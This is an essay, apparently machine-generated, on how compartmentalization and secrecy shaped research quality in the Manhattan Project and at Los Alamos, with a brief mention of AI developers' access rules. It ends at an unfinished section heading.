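# How secrecy and compartmentalization affect research quality: the record of classified programs and its bearing on AI safety work

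## How need-to-know rules divide a research program

Compartmentalization is the division of a program into groups that may not freely share information. Governments use it in secret research so that a spy or a careless talker can give away only part of the program's secrets. But it also limits what the program's own scientists can see. One group may repeat an experiment that another finished months ago, or rely on a number that someone in another group knows to be wrong. Since the Second World War, when the United States built the atomic bomb under such rules, people have argued about how much this harms research. AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) now face the same question in their own access rules.

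Much of the vocabulary comes from American government practice. Classification is a government's formal marking of information as secret, with legal penalties for disclosure. Franklin Roosevelt issued the first presidential directive on it in March 1940, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*. The present rules are set out in *Executive Order 13526, Classified National Security Information*, which Barack Obama signed in December 2009. The Congressional Research Service (2025) still treated it as current in December 2025. Under the order, an official may mark information Confidential if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave". The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage. Restricted Data, a category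 that includes nuclear weapon design, falls under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 instead.

Officials may not classify basic research that has no clear relation to national security, and they may not classify anything to hide inefficiency or administrative error. Mistakes that nobody with access knows enough to notice are more worrying for research than hidden ones, but the second rule does not address them because it bans only deliberate concealment.

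A clearance is official permission to see information up to a given level of secrecy. To see a classified document, a person also needs a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know, which means that the person's assigned job requires the information. A physicist with a Top Secret clearance therefore can't browse Top Secret physics at will. The need-to-know rule works only if someone can tell in advance what a job requires. That is usually possible for a machinist but often not for a researcher, who may need a fact they have never heard of and so can't ask for, while the colleague who has it may not know what the researcher is working on.

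A special access program is a classified program with a named access list and stricter controls than its secrecy level requires. Only a few very senior officials, such as the Secretaries of Defense and Energy, may create one, unless the President authorizes someone else. If no statute requires the program, they must first find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the ordinary access criteria would not protect it. Reading someone in means formally admitting them to the program and explaining what it is.

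### Outer and inner boundaries

Every secret program has an outer boundary that separates it from everyone else, and it may also have inner boundaries that separate groups within it. The wartime bomb project had both. The Nuclear Museum's *Security and Secrecy* (2014) describes its outer boundary of barbed wire, checkpoints, background checks and censored mail. Badge colors marked the inner boundaries. Construction workers and junior engineers generally wore red or blue badges and knew only their own tasks, while senior scientists wore white badges and generally knew that the aim was a bomb.

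A program can keep its results from outsiders without restricting what its own researchers share with each other. *Scientists with a secret* (Physics Today, 1976) reports that one group of physicists tried in the spring of 1939 to restrict knowledge of nuclear chain reactions, and that the profession's self-imposed censorship took more than a year to become fairly complete. Quist's *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, part of a guide concerned mainly with classification at the US Department of Energy, says the withheld results still circulated among American researchers in the same field. The censorship therefore kept the papers from readers in Berlin but hindered American fission physicists rather little.

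The two barriers also do different kinds of harm. An outer boundary cuts a program off from the world's experts and keeps its results from outsiders who could build on them. Inner boundaries keep groups within the program from sharing their work with each other. A scientist who complains of "secrecy" at a weapons laboratory may mean either one, and the remedies differ. Admitting an outside expert to review a project, for example, doesn't help two groups inside it that still aren't allowed to talk to each other.

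### The Manhattan Project and Groves's rule

The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb, cost about $2 billion and employed tens of thousands of people. General Leslie Groves ran it from September 1942 to the end of 1946, according to the foreword to his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, which the blog Isegoria excerpted in *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his part* (2025). The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists designed the bomb. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium, and reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium. Arthur Compton's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago and Ernest Lawrence's Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, both university laboratories, did much of the underlying research. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who led the government's civilian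 science effort, oversaw the work before the Army took over. Leo Szilard, a physicist on the project, became one of the most outspoken critics of how Groves ran it.

Groves wrote in his memoir that compartmentalization was "the very heart of security". *Security and the Manhattan Project*, by the National Counterintelligence Center, quotes his rule that every worker was to know "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else". The project's regulations directed managers to put employees, as far as possible, into small teams that each worked on their own phase of the job, and to forbid them to inspect or discuss the work of others. The Army also split up the blueprints of the production plants so that no one could learn much about the whole from his share, and it told plant managers to divide their orders for raw materials among several suppliers.

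Security officers did not believe they could keep so large a project wholly secret, so they limited what any one person could reveal, hoping that no single leak would be useful. They had reason to worry, since Soviet agents obtained information from Berkeley, Chicago and Los Alamos. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves also feared that an enemy network could reconstruct the project from stray phrases and place names. Today's executive order on classification addresses a similar concern. Under it, officials may classify a collection of individually unclassified facts if the combination reveals something that the separate facts do not. Keeping facts apart also makes research harder, because discoveries often happen when someone puts together two facts that meant little separately.

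Groves also wrote that the rule made the work more efficient by making people "stick to their knitting" instead of satisfying their curiosity. If he was right, compartmentalization benefits research apart from its effect on security, and the scientists who complained about it were partly complaining about discipline.

### A program of 100 researchers

Without need-to-know rules, each researcher in a program of 100 could talk to the 99 others, which makes 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 possible pairs. One informant among them could in principle learn and betray all of the program's secrets.

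If a program divides 100 researchers into ten sealed groups of ten, the number of pairs who can talk to each other falls from 4,950 to 450 (45 in each group), a reduction of 91 percent. An informant who knows all of his own group's work and nothing else can then expose a tenth of the program's work instead of all of it, assuming the groups hold equal shares.

If one liaison from each group may also talk to the other nine liaisons, the number of pairs who may talk rises by 45 to 495, and everyone is linked. A researcher can reach a colleague in another group in at most three steps, by going through the two groups' liaisons. The added security risk is modest on average. Even if every liaison comes to know the whole program, an informant who is equally likely to be any of the 100 people exposes an average of 19 percent of the work, because he has a 90 percent chance of exposing a tenth of it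 and a 10 percent chance of exposing all of it.

Liaisons may work very well in some programs, but a chain of three people is a poor substitute for a conversation. The researcher must think the fact worth mentioning, the first liaison must see which group could use it, and the second must find the right person there. If each step succeeds half the time, the message arrives one time in eight.

Errors are a related problem, because someone who has made one doesn't know there is anything to share with other groups. Suppose five of a researcher's 99 colleagues would recognize a particular mistake on sight, and the program assigns people to groups at random. There is about a 39 percent chance that at least one of the five is among the researcher's nine teammates. Real programs group people by specialty, which makes teammates more likely to catch mistakes within that specialty but less likely to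 catch those that only someone from another field would spot.

The Manhattan Project had something close to these liaisons. In June 1943 Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer agreed on rules for exchanges between Chicago and Los Alamos. The agreement named the individuals who could exchange information, limited them to data that would help both laboratories, and excluded whole subjects, including production reactors and the timetables of various developments. The most sensitive matters could be discussed only when Oppenheimer or a designated group leader visited Chicago. Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, worried that the rules might be too strict, and within weeks Oppenheimer was uneasy about the channels as well. In December 1942 Compton had suggested a different remedy, which was to increase the number of responsible people exempt from compartmentalization.

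### What research quality means

Participants in these disputes have used "good research" to mean that a program catches its errors, gets ideas to the people who can use them, works quickly, or keeps its researchers motivated.

Quist argues that more errors may survive in a classified report because it has few readers, and possibly none with the expertise to review it closely. Ideas often reach open laboratories through a "technological gatekeeper", a well-connected colleague who picks up news from outside and passes it on. Quist reports that no such gatekeepers were apparent in classified fields, where information moved mostly through written reports. He suggests that need-to-know rules may be one reason, since they can prevent a scientist from discussing a problem with a gatekeeper in another group, even if both hold the same clearance. He adds that research slows when groups duplicate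 one another's work. Secrecy also reduces motivation, in his account, because scientists work partly for the respect of their peers and fewer peers can know what they did.

Speed and research quality can conflict. A careful review catches errors but takes weeks. A team that keeps to its own task may finish sooner but miss the idea that would have made half its work unnecessary. Groves was clear that speed came first, even ahead of security. In July 1943 he ordered a clearance for Oppenheimer, despite a long file on Oppenheimer's Communist associations, because he thought the project could not do without him.

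### Why causes are hard to establish

The effect of compartmentalization on the Manhattan Project is hard to isolate because there was no comparable project without it. Historians can't simply compare the years before and after Groves took over. The civilian committee that ran the uranium work from June 1940 already required strict compartmentalization, and the Army extended it from research to nearly everything else. In the same period, the program grew from university contracts into an industry, with enormous funding and wartime urgency. Money and urgency could explain any speedup after 1942, and size could explain failures to coordinate, since large organizations without secrets also have departments that don't talk to each other.

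Later comparisons have a similar weakness. Quist quotes a research manager at a US weapons laboratory who saw far more progress in unclassified fields than in classified ones. The manager may well have been right, but the fields also differ in subject, staff and purpose, and outsiders can't see much of the progress in the classified ones. Much of Quist's case rests on similar opinions from experienced people, which are useful but can't show how much of the difference secrecy caused.

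The records have gaps, and secrecy produced some of them. In *General Leslie Groves's Interview Part 4*, published by the oral-history archive Voices of the Manhattan Project, Groves recalled seeing no reason to report that his engineers could not develop the barrier, a porous membrane needed for one method of uranium enrichment. He said he would not have told Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, "anything about what really counted". Witnesses lower down often could not have known much about the whole program, and officials gave workers at one Oak Ridge plant a plausible but false account of what they were making. A person who never learned what another group knew is poorly placed to judge, years later, whether hearing it would have helped.

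Many of the witnesses also had a stake in the dispute. Szilard told Congress after the war that compartmentalization had kept scientists from realizing that they could produce enough uranium-235 for bombs, and that without it the country could have had the weapon eighteen months earlier. He may have been right about the missed connection, but he had opposed the project's leadership from the start. In another interview, held by the Nuclear Museum, Groves recalled Conant's warning that Szilard wanted scientists to run the project and resented both Conant and Bush. Szilard also said elsewhere that compartmentalization was not very successful because significant matters leaked through anyway, which is hard to reconcile with a delay of a year and a half. Groves was defending his own policy in his memoir. James Franck, a physicist who disliked the rules, is perhaps a better witness than either,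 since he conceded in September 1945 that the officers had to be unrelenting but still said that the rules had wasted talent and time, though he did not estimate how much.

Popular histories add a bias toward the scientists. Goldberg (1995) noted in *Groves and the Scientists* that they have made much of the scientists' brilliant performance, though the scientists' work was only one of many critical components. Readers therefore hear more from the scientists, whom the rules annoyed most, than from the engineers and plant managers, for whom the rules may have worked tolerably well.

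The security benefit is no easier to measure. The National Counterintelligence Center judged that Soviet espionage got its most useful results at Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer had insisted on regular colloquia across groups. But Los Alamos held the design of the bomb, and a spy there would have been valuable under almost any rules, so this doesn't show that the colloquia helped the spies. To find out whether they did, one would need to separate what each informant learned from his own job from what he learned only because colleagues could talk to him. Claims about lost ideas and missed errors need similar evidence. They are most convincing when documents show who held a fact, who needed it and which rule kept them apart, and when there is some reason to think that the two would otherwise have spoken.

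## Open discussion behind a closed fence at Los Alamos

Los Alamos was the one large exception to Groves's rule. Guards and censors cut the laboratory off from the world, but inside it scientists could hear about most of one another's work. The arrangement grew out of difficulties in 1942, when eight institutions were studying the fast-neutron reactions on which a bomb would depend. The physicist John Manley spent that summer travelling among them to collect results for Oppenheimer's theorists at Berkeley. Thorpe and Shapin (2000), in *Who Was J. Robert Oppenheimer?*, report that Manley, Oppenheimer, Compton and Conant soon decided this was a poor way to run the project and recommended a single site. A remote site also made openness less risky, since ideas were less likely to get out.

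One fence separated the Army post at Los Alamos from the rest of New Mexico, and a second separated the laboratory, known as the Technical Area, from the town where its staff lived. Residents could not keep personal journals, and some famous physicists used false names (Enrico Fermi became Farmer). In April 1943 Oppenheimer proposed a cover story to Groves, that the laboratory was developing a new electrical rocket, partly because it would explain the loud noises. However, neither fence kept one group of scientists from another.

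Within the Manhattan Project as a whole, though, Los Alamos was itself a compartment. It could get information from other sites when it needed and asked for it, but it was not to send any out without Groves's approval.

### What Groves conceded and what he kept

Groves first wanted the senior scientists to become Army officers, and Oppenheimer agreed and even took the physical examination. But Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, physicists working on radar at MIT, told him that a military hierarchy would stop scientists from criticizing their superiors. In a letter to Conant of February 1, 1943, printed in Oppenheimer's *Letters and Recollections* (1980), he passed on their conditions for joining. One, with which he said he fully agreed, was that the military could carry out security measures but the laboratory must decide which ones to apply.

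Oppenheimer got much of what he asked for. Groves and Conant (1943), in the *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer*, made the scientific director responsible for secrecy among the civilian staff and their families. The Army's guards would enforce "the secrecy precautions deemed necessary by the Scientific Director". The laboratory would be civilian at first and switch to commissioned officers no earlier than January 1944, but the switch never happened. The laboratory's official history treats the arrangement as a guarantee against military control of what scientists told one another, which slightly overstates its protection because Oppenheimer still reported to Groves.

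The weekly colloquium put this freedom into practice. Hans Bethe, who headed the Theoretical Division, proposed it in early May 1943. The Governing Board, a committee of division leaders and administrators, approved it on condition that someone supervise the meetings carefully, and assigned the physicist Edward Teller to organize them. A second body, the Coordinating Council, brought together the leaders of divisions and of the smaller groups within them to discuss technical work in more detail than the Board had time for.

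The Nuclear Museum's *Innovation Through Teamwork* includes two veterans' memories of the colloquia. Haskell Sheinberg remembered speakers describing their progress, then their main problems, and then asking who could help. Ben Diven said that people with no connection to a group very often came up with ideas that turned out to be important. He also remembered that there was no compartmentalization and that Oppenheimer insisted everything could be discussed.

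At the first wartime colloquium, Oppenheimer reviewed the laboratory's whole program, and Groves told him that he and the post commander were "disturbed" by it. In *Here's your damned organization chart*, Seidel (1993) says Oppenheimer replied that the meetings could improve security, because people who understood the work would better understand why it had to stay secret. Groves let the colloquium continue for the sake of morale and unity, but he forbade discussion of other laboratories' work and of production schedules. The restricted channel between Los Alamos and Chicago, agreed that June, followed the same policy. Teller complained that the limits went against the spirit of the colloquium. Topics had to be connected with the work at Los Alamos, a test he found too vague for meetings that were supposed to produce new ideas.

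Groves also limited who could attend. The colloquium admitted only "staff members", meaning people with at least a first degree in science, and each needed someone to vouch for them. Oppenheimer vouched for the senior scientists, and others needed statements from three laboratory employees. The rule excluded most civilian technicians and most of the Special Engineer Detachment, the enlisted soldiers with technical skills whom the Army assigned to the laboratory. By May 1945 these soldiers made up roughly half of a workforce of just over 2,200. If the rule still worked the same way then, it kept out more than a quarter of the laboratory, not counting civilian technicians.

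The laboratory's size also created barriers, even without security restrictions. In November 1943 Oppenheimer warned the Governing Board that the laboratory had become so complicated that relations between divisions were now a problem. That month the laboratory set up a Liaison Committee to handle communication with other sites, and by January the committee also had to work on communication inside Los Alamos.

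It is hard to tell whether the colloquium spread ideas or mainly raised morale. Bethe and the theorist Victor Weisskopf thought free discussion mattered to the work itself, and Weisskopf said that each person had to know the whole thing to be creative. But David Hawkins, who wrote the official history, thought the colloquium did more to maintain a sense of common effort than to provide information, and Groves agreed. Weisskopf himself said of the Coordinating Council that the feeling of knowing what was going on was important even if it was an illusion. Diven and Sheinberg give the best testimony that the colloquium spread ideas, but they were speaking long after the war and neither named a particular idea that came out of one. Much of the useful exchange may have happened in offices and corridors, in which case the colloquium would have contributed mainly by helping people learn whom to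 go and see.

### Condon's resignation

Edward Condon, the Westinghouse physicist whom Oppenheimer had chosen as his deputy, left before the first colloquium. He resigned on April 26, 1943, after about six weeks, and told Oppenheimer that compartmentalization meant doing "an extremely difficult job with three hands tied behind your back". According to Seidel, Condon believed the security rules would prevent effective contact with the other parts of the project, on which Los Alamos depended. The encyclopedia entry *Edward Condon* links the quarrel to Groves's objection to a conversation between Oppenheimer and Compton, the head of the Chicago laboratory. Condon was therefore complaining largely about the barriers between sites, which Groves kept in place.

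Condon later gave a more complicated account. In *Edward Condon* (Weiner, 1968), he listed several reasons and admitted that he could no longer tell which had been decisive. Westinghouse wanted him back for its radar work. Los Alamos was short of water and power, and its scientists could not deal directly with suppliers. There was no high school for his daughter. Condon also understood that anyone who moved inside the fence would have to stay until six months after the war. A few months later he took a job at Lawrence's laboratory in Berkeley, which was part of the same project and also very secretive, but his family could live normally there.

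That later move suggests that secrecy alone would not have driven him out. But Condon admitted that his memory was imperfect. For about twenty years he believed that he had composed the *Los Alamos Primer*, the report used to brief newcomers, until he saw a declassified copy and found that he had only written up lectures by the physicist Robert Serber. His 1943 letter is better evidence of what he was angry about that spring, although a resignation letter may leave out personal reasons such as the school problem.

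### Implosion, from proposal to test

The hardest problem at Los Alamos was how to set off a plutonium bomb. If stray neutrons start the chain reaction before the bomb's material has come together, most of the explosive power is lost. The first plan was a gun that fired one piece of material into another. Late in 1942 Oppenheimer was already sending Conant limits on impurities in plutonium, because some impurities produce stray neutrons. He estimated that each impurity present at its limit would add about five percentage points to the chance of a premature explosion.

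Seth Neddermeyer, a physicist from the National Bureau of Standards, proposed a different method, implosion, at the laboratory's opening conference in April 1943. He wanted to surround the material with high explosives and squeeze it inward. The conference began with Serber's lectures because most of those present had seen only part of the project. Others had mentioned similar ideas before, but Neddermeyer took this one up after hearing the whole bomb problem explained, which counts in favor of open discussion. Most of his colleagues were not persuaded because they doubted that an explosion could squeeze anything evenly enough. Oppenheimer let him try with a small group, and that limited support from a manager kept work on the unpopular idea going through the summer.

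The next advance came from John von Neumann, a mathematician who had worked on explosives for the military and who visited Los Alamos in the autumn of 1943. He argued for using much more explosive to get a faster and more even squeeze. He and Teller then realized that the pressure would compress the metal itself, so a bomb could use less plutonium. The Governing Board raised implosion's priority soon afterwards. Open discussion helped once von Neumann was there, since he could talk to Teller as well as to Neddermeyer's group. But the laboratory had by then discussed implosion freely for about six months without seeing how much it could gain from it, because it lacked someone who knew explosives.

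Oppenheimer also recruited George Kistiakowsky, a chemist and explosives expert, who took over the experimental work from Neddermeyer in mid-1944. This was an ordinary management decision, and not a very happy one. Neddermeyer preferred to work slowly with a few people, and he later said he had never looked up to Oppenheimer, whom he considered an intellectual snob.

By the spring of 1944 the tests were still producing uneven compression. James Tuck, a physicist with the British mission, suggested explosive lenses, charges that combine fast and slow explosives to bend a detonation wave into the required shape, much as a glass lens bends light. Tuck knew about such charges from British work on armor-piercing weapons. He was at Los Alamos only because Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed at Quebec in August 1943 to resume cooperation on the bomb, after the Americans had largely shut the British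 out. If the project had stayed as closed to the British as it was in early 1943, the laboratory would have had to find the idea some other way. It might have done so, but the need was about to become urgent.

Emilio Segrè's group was measuring spontaneous fission, in which a nucleus splits and releases neutrons without being hit by one. The first measurements, at Berkeley in the spring of 1943, used tiny samples of plutonium made in a cyclotron. In 1944 the group measured reactor-made plutonium, which contained more of an isotope that fissions spontaneously, and found a far higher rate. Purifying the plutonium more carefully would not help, because the neutrons came from the plutonium itself, and the gun was too slow to work with plutonium that released so many. On July 17 the project's leaders gave up the plutonium gun, and implosion became the only way to use the plutonium that the Hanford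 reactors were about to produce.

A small group, not the colloquium or an outside visitor, made that discovery with careful measurements and a new sample from another site. Even a fully compartmentalized laboratory would probably have sent such a result to its director quickly, because it threatened one of the two bombs Los Alamos was building.

Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory in August. He took people from several divisions to form the Explosives Division, under Kistiakowsky, and another division, under Bacher, to work on the implosion device and its physics. By July 1945 the two employed almost 35 percent of the laboratory's personnel. Openness plausibly made the change easier, since staff who had heard reports on implosion would have needed less explanation when they moved to it, though this is a guess. It is clearer that a director with the authority to move people, and a general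 who could get him almost any supplies he wanted, redirected the laboratory in weeks.

In the last year, the laboratory looked less and less like a university. William Parsons, the Navy captain in charge of ordnance, wanted a committee of "ruthless, brutal people" to enforce schedules and design decisions. In March 1945 Oppenheimer set up a milder version, the Cowpuncher Committee, to drive the implosion program to completion. Academic habits still sometimes prevailed. When Groves wanted junior officers to command the enlisted men at the explosives sites, Kistiakowsky objected that some of the men would have as much technical training as the officers, and that divided authority would damage progress. Thorpe and Shapin think his opposition was decisive. On July 16, 1945, the laboratory exploded a plutonium implosion bomb in the New Mexico desert in the Trinity test.

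Open discussion helped produce the first proposal and made the visitors more useful. Von Neumann and Tuck, who made the two clearest technical rescues, both brought outside knowledge into the laboratory. After July 1944, progress came mostly from management.

### What the spies could learn

Soviet intelligence had at least three sources at Los Alamos, and they stood at very different distances from the colloquium.

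Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, arrived with the British mission in August 1944 and joined the theoretical group that calculated how implosion would unfold. During 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He was easily the most valuable of the three, mostly because of his job. He would have learned how implosion worked under any system that let him do his calculations. Openness probably helped him learn about the rest of the bomb, since he could attend colloquia and ask colleagues about components his own group did not handle. He also passed on production rates for uranium-235 and plutonium, although Groves had barred production schedules from the colloquium, so either colleagues discussed the figures in conversation despite the ban or he got them elsewhere.

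Theodore Hall was eighteen when he came to Los Alamos in early 1944. He worked on experiments that tested implosion, and he told the Soviets about the method after making contact with them that autumn. He too could have learned the basic idea from his own work. As a member of the scientific staff he could probably attend the colloquium, where he would have learned more about how the parts of the project fitted together and how seriously the laboratory took each one.

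David Greenglass was an Army machinist in a shop that made parts for the explosive lens program. The attendance rule would have kept him out of the colloquium. He gave the Soviets rough sketches of lens molds and an account of the bomb pieced together from his work and from talk around him. Some scientists later considered his material crude, although it supported reports from better-placed sources. His case counts against the view that the colloquium was the main leak, since he gathered his information without it, and slightly against compartmentalization, since the rules were supposed to keep workers like him ignorant.

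Sealing the groups off from one another would therefore have somewhat narrowed what the Soviets learned. Fuchs might have known less about components outside his specialty, and Hall less about the overall design, but both would still have known about implosion. In Fuchs's case, the decision to let him into the laboratory mattered more, and Groves made it by accepting British assurances about the members of the British mission. That mission brought Los Alamos both the explosive lens and Fuchs, which supports Condon's remark to Weiner that one could argue the British reliance on refugee scientists both ways.

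The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a close copy of the American plutonium design, in August 1949. David Holloway, who wrote the standard history of the Soviet program, estimated that espionage saved the program one to two years. A US congressional committee had earlier put the saving at eighteen months or more. These estimates depend on guessing how fast Soviet scientists would have worked without espionage. They showed they were capable in 1951, when they tested a bomb of their own design that was lighter and more powerful than the copy. Even with a description of the American bomb, they still had to find uranium and build reactors.

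Both figures cover all Soviet atomic espionage, including information from Britain and other American sites. The part that depended on open discussion inside Los Alamos must be smaller, and it may have been a matter of months, given how much Fuchs and Hall learned from their own jobs. Even a few months might justify a good deal of inefficiency if a program's main aim were to delay a rival who has a spy inside.

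### How much of the success openness explains

The gain on the American side is harder to quantify. In the Nuclear Museum's account, the historian David Kaiser says that the work could not have succeeded without something like the colloquium. Many Los Alamos physicists believed much the same, and they tended to give Oppenheimer the credit. Thorpe and Shapin explain this by pointing out that many people were unsure whether Los Alamos was an Army base, a university department or a large engineering project, and that those who felt sure disagreed. So they kept arguing about who could give orders to whom and who could talk to whom. The scientists preferred to see it as a community of colleagues, and they made Oppenheimer the representative of that view. They came to see him as the man who knew everything that was going on and who protected them from the generals, even though he had originally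 been happy to put on a uniform.

Thorpe and Shapin present this as the view of many influential scientists, especially physicists, and say it is not the only one. Nearly all their testimony about Oppenheimer dates from after the bomb had worked, when people had good reason to remember the laboratory fondly. They found no wartime comments on his leadership, and there may never have been many, since the security rules forbade keeping journals. They still think the later accounts broadly reflect what people felt at the time. That seems reasonable, but the accounts are much weaker evidence of what helped the project, because people can sincerely remember enjoying a colloquium and be wrong about how it affected work on the bomb.

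Goldberg defended Groves by pointing to everything the bomb required besides physicists. In *Big Science*, Goldberg (1995) even denies that the bomb was "science-based technology." He argues that new technology needs only earlier technology, and that scientists help mostly by raising possibilities others would not consider. The civilian research office handed the project to the Army Corps of Engineers because it would need huge production plants. Thomas Hughes, a historian of technology whom Thorpe and Shapin discuss, similarly emphasizes the Corps's experience with large projects and the long practice of companies such as General Electric and Du Pont in getting scientists, engineers and managers to work together.

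The history of implosion supports about half of Goldberg's view. Explosive lenses came from earlier weapons technology, and Neddermeyer's proposal is an example of a scientist raising a possibility that others had dismissed. But the laboratory abandoned the plutonium gun because of a nuclear physics measurement that engineering experience could not have supplied. Goldberg is more convincing about who deserves credit than about how science relates to technology. However good its discussions were, Los Alamos could not have built a bomb without the fissile material from Oak Ridge and Hanford.

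Those plants also provide the most obvious test of the claim that openness caused the success. They succeeded under much stricter compartmentalization, so openness can't have been necessary for every hard technical job in the project. I think openness mattered more at Los Alamos, because free discussion should help most with invention. Los Alamos had to invent a weapon, whereas the plants mostly had to build and run processes that others had worked out. But that is a considerably narrower claim. Los Alamos also differed from the plants in other ways, above all in having gathered an extraordinary share of the world's best physicists in one place. With that staff, a more compartmentalized laboratory might also have succeeded, only later.

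Even a delay would have had a limited effect on the whole program. The uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima used the gun method, not implosion. A slower implosion program would have postponed Trinity and the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

The best wartime evidence for the scientists' side concerns recruitment. In his letter of February 1943, Oppenheimer told Conant that unless Rabi's conditions were met, the laboratory would lose the MIT physicists, and others who had already agreed to join might reconsider. He was bargaining, so he had some reason to exaggerate. But Bacher's letter of acceptance was also his resignation, to take effect on the day the Army took over. Later in February, Oppenheimer named Bethe and Bacher as the two men he least wanted to do without. Bethe later proposed the colloquium, and Bacher ran one of the two divisions that made implosion work.

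## Ideas and warnings that did not cross between wartime sites

Most of the Manhattan Project worked under stricter secrecy rules than Los Alamos did. The project's laboratories and plants depended on one another's results, but a researcher at one site usually could not find out what another site was doing. Even people who are willing to help each other have no reason to ask permission to talk if they don't know about each other's work.

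Even when one site was allowed to question another, the answer could mislead. In *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, a memorandum prepared for a meeting with Vannevar Bush, Szilard (1944) described what the Chicago laboratory called the "question-answer game". Du Pont, the company building the Hanford reactors, might ask Chicago what distance between reactors would be safe. The physicists would make the most pessimistic assumptions possible and answer ten miles, because nobody had asked them to weigh safety against cost. The site plan called for 180 miles of road and 160 miles of railroad. Szilard thought Chicago would have answered very differently if it had been dealing with the problem as a whole, and he complained that knowledge could not be passed on "in the form of a well-wrapped package".

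### The small bomb that Columbia missed

Szilard's most serious charge concerned Columbia University, where he worked before moving to Chicago. He and Enrico Fermi studied fission there, while the chemist Harold Urey studied ways to separate uranium-235, about 0.7 percent of natural uranium, from uranium-238, which makes up nearly all the rest. Szilard wrote that from autumn 1940 the rules prohibited free discussion between the groups. Contracts placed that November specified that he and Fermi were not to learn about the centrifuge, a separation method that the Navy was supporting. So nobody at Columbia put the two subjects together and saw that a bomb made of separated uranium-235 could be small. Szilard thought the American government might never have known this if the British had not pointed it out in mid-1941.

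In 1939 Szilard and the physicist Walter Zinn made measurements that bore on the fission cross section of uranium-235, which measures how readily a neutron splits the nucleus. When the rules ended his talks with Urey, Szilard was too discouraged to work up the results, and they went unused. He was sure that he and Urey would have done the simple calculation that followed if Urey had known the value and they had expected real support for isotope separation.

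Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at Birmingham, had already done the calculation. In a chain reaction, each fission releases neutrons that can cause further fissions, but in a small piece of uranium too many neutrons escape through the surface. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) calculated the size at which the neutrons gained balance those lost. They assumed a cross section of 10⁻²³ square centimeters and a density of 15 grams per cubic centimeter, so that a neutron would travel 2.6 centimeters on average before hitting a nucleus. The critical radius was 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimeters. A sphere of that size weighs about 600 grams, and they suggested about a kilogram for a bomb.

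The critical mass is very sensitive to the cross section. Halving the cross section doubles the distance a neutron travels and therefore the critical radius, which makes the mass eight times larger. Frisch and Peierls had to estimate the cross section from theory, and their critical mass was far too low, although *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) judges the analysis fundamentally sound. In 1941 the MAUD Committee, set up by the British government to pursue the idea, arrived at ten kilograms. All else equal, a cross section about two and a half times smaller would account for the difference. A measured value would therefore have been useful, as Szilard said. But his memorandum gives no figure and does not say whether he and Zinn had measured fission by the fast neutrons a bomb depends on.

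The dates weaken Szilard's explanation, because Frisch and Peierls wrote in March 1940, at least six months before the rule he blamed. During those months he could still talk to Urey, and by his own account they discussed centrifuges. On June 15 he, Fermi and Urey all attended a meeting on uranium at the National Bureau of Standards. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account of the project published in 1945, the group recommended work on a chain reaction in ordinary uranium mixed with carbon. The Americans with the relevant knowledge were able to meet, but they were thinking mainly about a different problem from the one Frisch and Peierls had addressed.

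The Birmingham calculation did not depend on secret data either. Frisch and Peierls warned that Germany might be developing the same weapon, since "all the theoretical data bearing on this problem are published". They wanted to keep German scientists from hearing even a rumor of the connection between isotope separation and a bomb. Szilard's complaint therefore has some force after autumn 1940, because keeping fission and isotope separation work apart obstructed that connection. But each Columbia group could in principle have made the connection alone, from the open literature.

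British officials at first refused to tell Frisch and Peierls what the committee was doing with their own idea, because of their foreign origins, and relented only after Peierls protested. Szilard was therefore too generous to Britain when he credited its success to a handful of physicists who were "not subject to compartmentalization". But the British did deal with their mistake sooner than the Americans dealt with theirs.

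The American government was also slow for reasons that had little to do with separating research groups. Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, chaired the government's uranium committee from October 1939. The committee received its first $6,000 in February 1940. Participants in the June meeting asked for about $140,000, and Columbia got a contract for $40,000 in November. Smyth puts the total for all approved uranium projects at about $300,000 by November 1941, when the radar laboratory at MIT had a budget of several million. The committee would surely have spent more if it had believed in a uranium bomb, though spending more might also have convinced it sooner.

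Briggs also held back information. Szilard wrote that between November 1940 and November 1941 Briggs withheld relevant information from members of his own committee. Mark Oliphant, a Birmingham physicist who visited the United States in the summer of 1941, recalled that Briggs had put the British reports in his safe. Ptak (2008), a bookseller who writes about the history of science, reproduces this recollection. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, the physicist Samuel Allison was surprised to learn from Oliphant's visit that Briggs had kept the committee uninformed. A single official thus kept the British calculation from the Americans best able to judge it, perhaps out of caution about secrecy, lethargy, or both.

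Bush learned of the British findings without going through Briggs when the government's London office sent him a draft of the MAUD report in July 1941. The draft said that a bomb could be ready in about two years and that an existing aircraft could carry it. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* credits the British report with helping to turn the American effort around. Bush then had a committee of the National Academy of Sciences study the critical mass and destructive power of a bomb, partly to verify the British findings. After two earlier reports that year, the National Academy of Sciences (1941) made an explosive using uranium-235 the special objective of its November 6 report. In December the government enlarged the program.

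One barrier was useful. Nobody gave the Academy committee the British report, so Smyth treats the two studies as independent evaluations. The Academy's study was more conservative but still supported expansion, and that support is better evidence than an endorsement by people who had read the British report. Experiments on pooling information have found similar advantages in keeping people apart for a while. The studies were not fully independent, though. Arthur Compton, who chaired the committee, and Ernest Lawrence, a member, had talked with other physicists about the prospects that summer and autumn, and Bush had told the committee which question to answer.

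The autumn 1940 rule could have delayed the discovery by at most about nine months, until the British draft reached Bush in July 1941. Szilard's postwar estimate of an eighteen-month delay would put its start in January 1940, well before the rule existed, so other delays would have to account for the rest.

### The rest of Szilard's list

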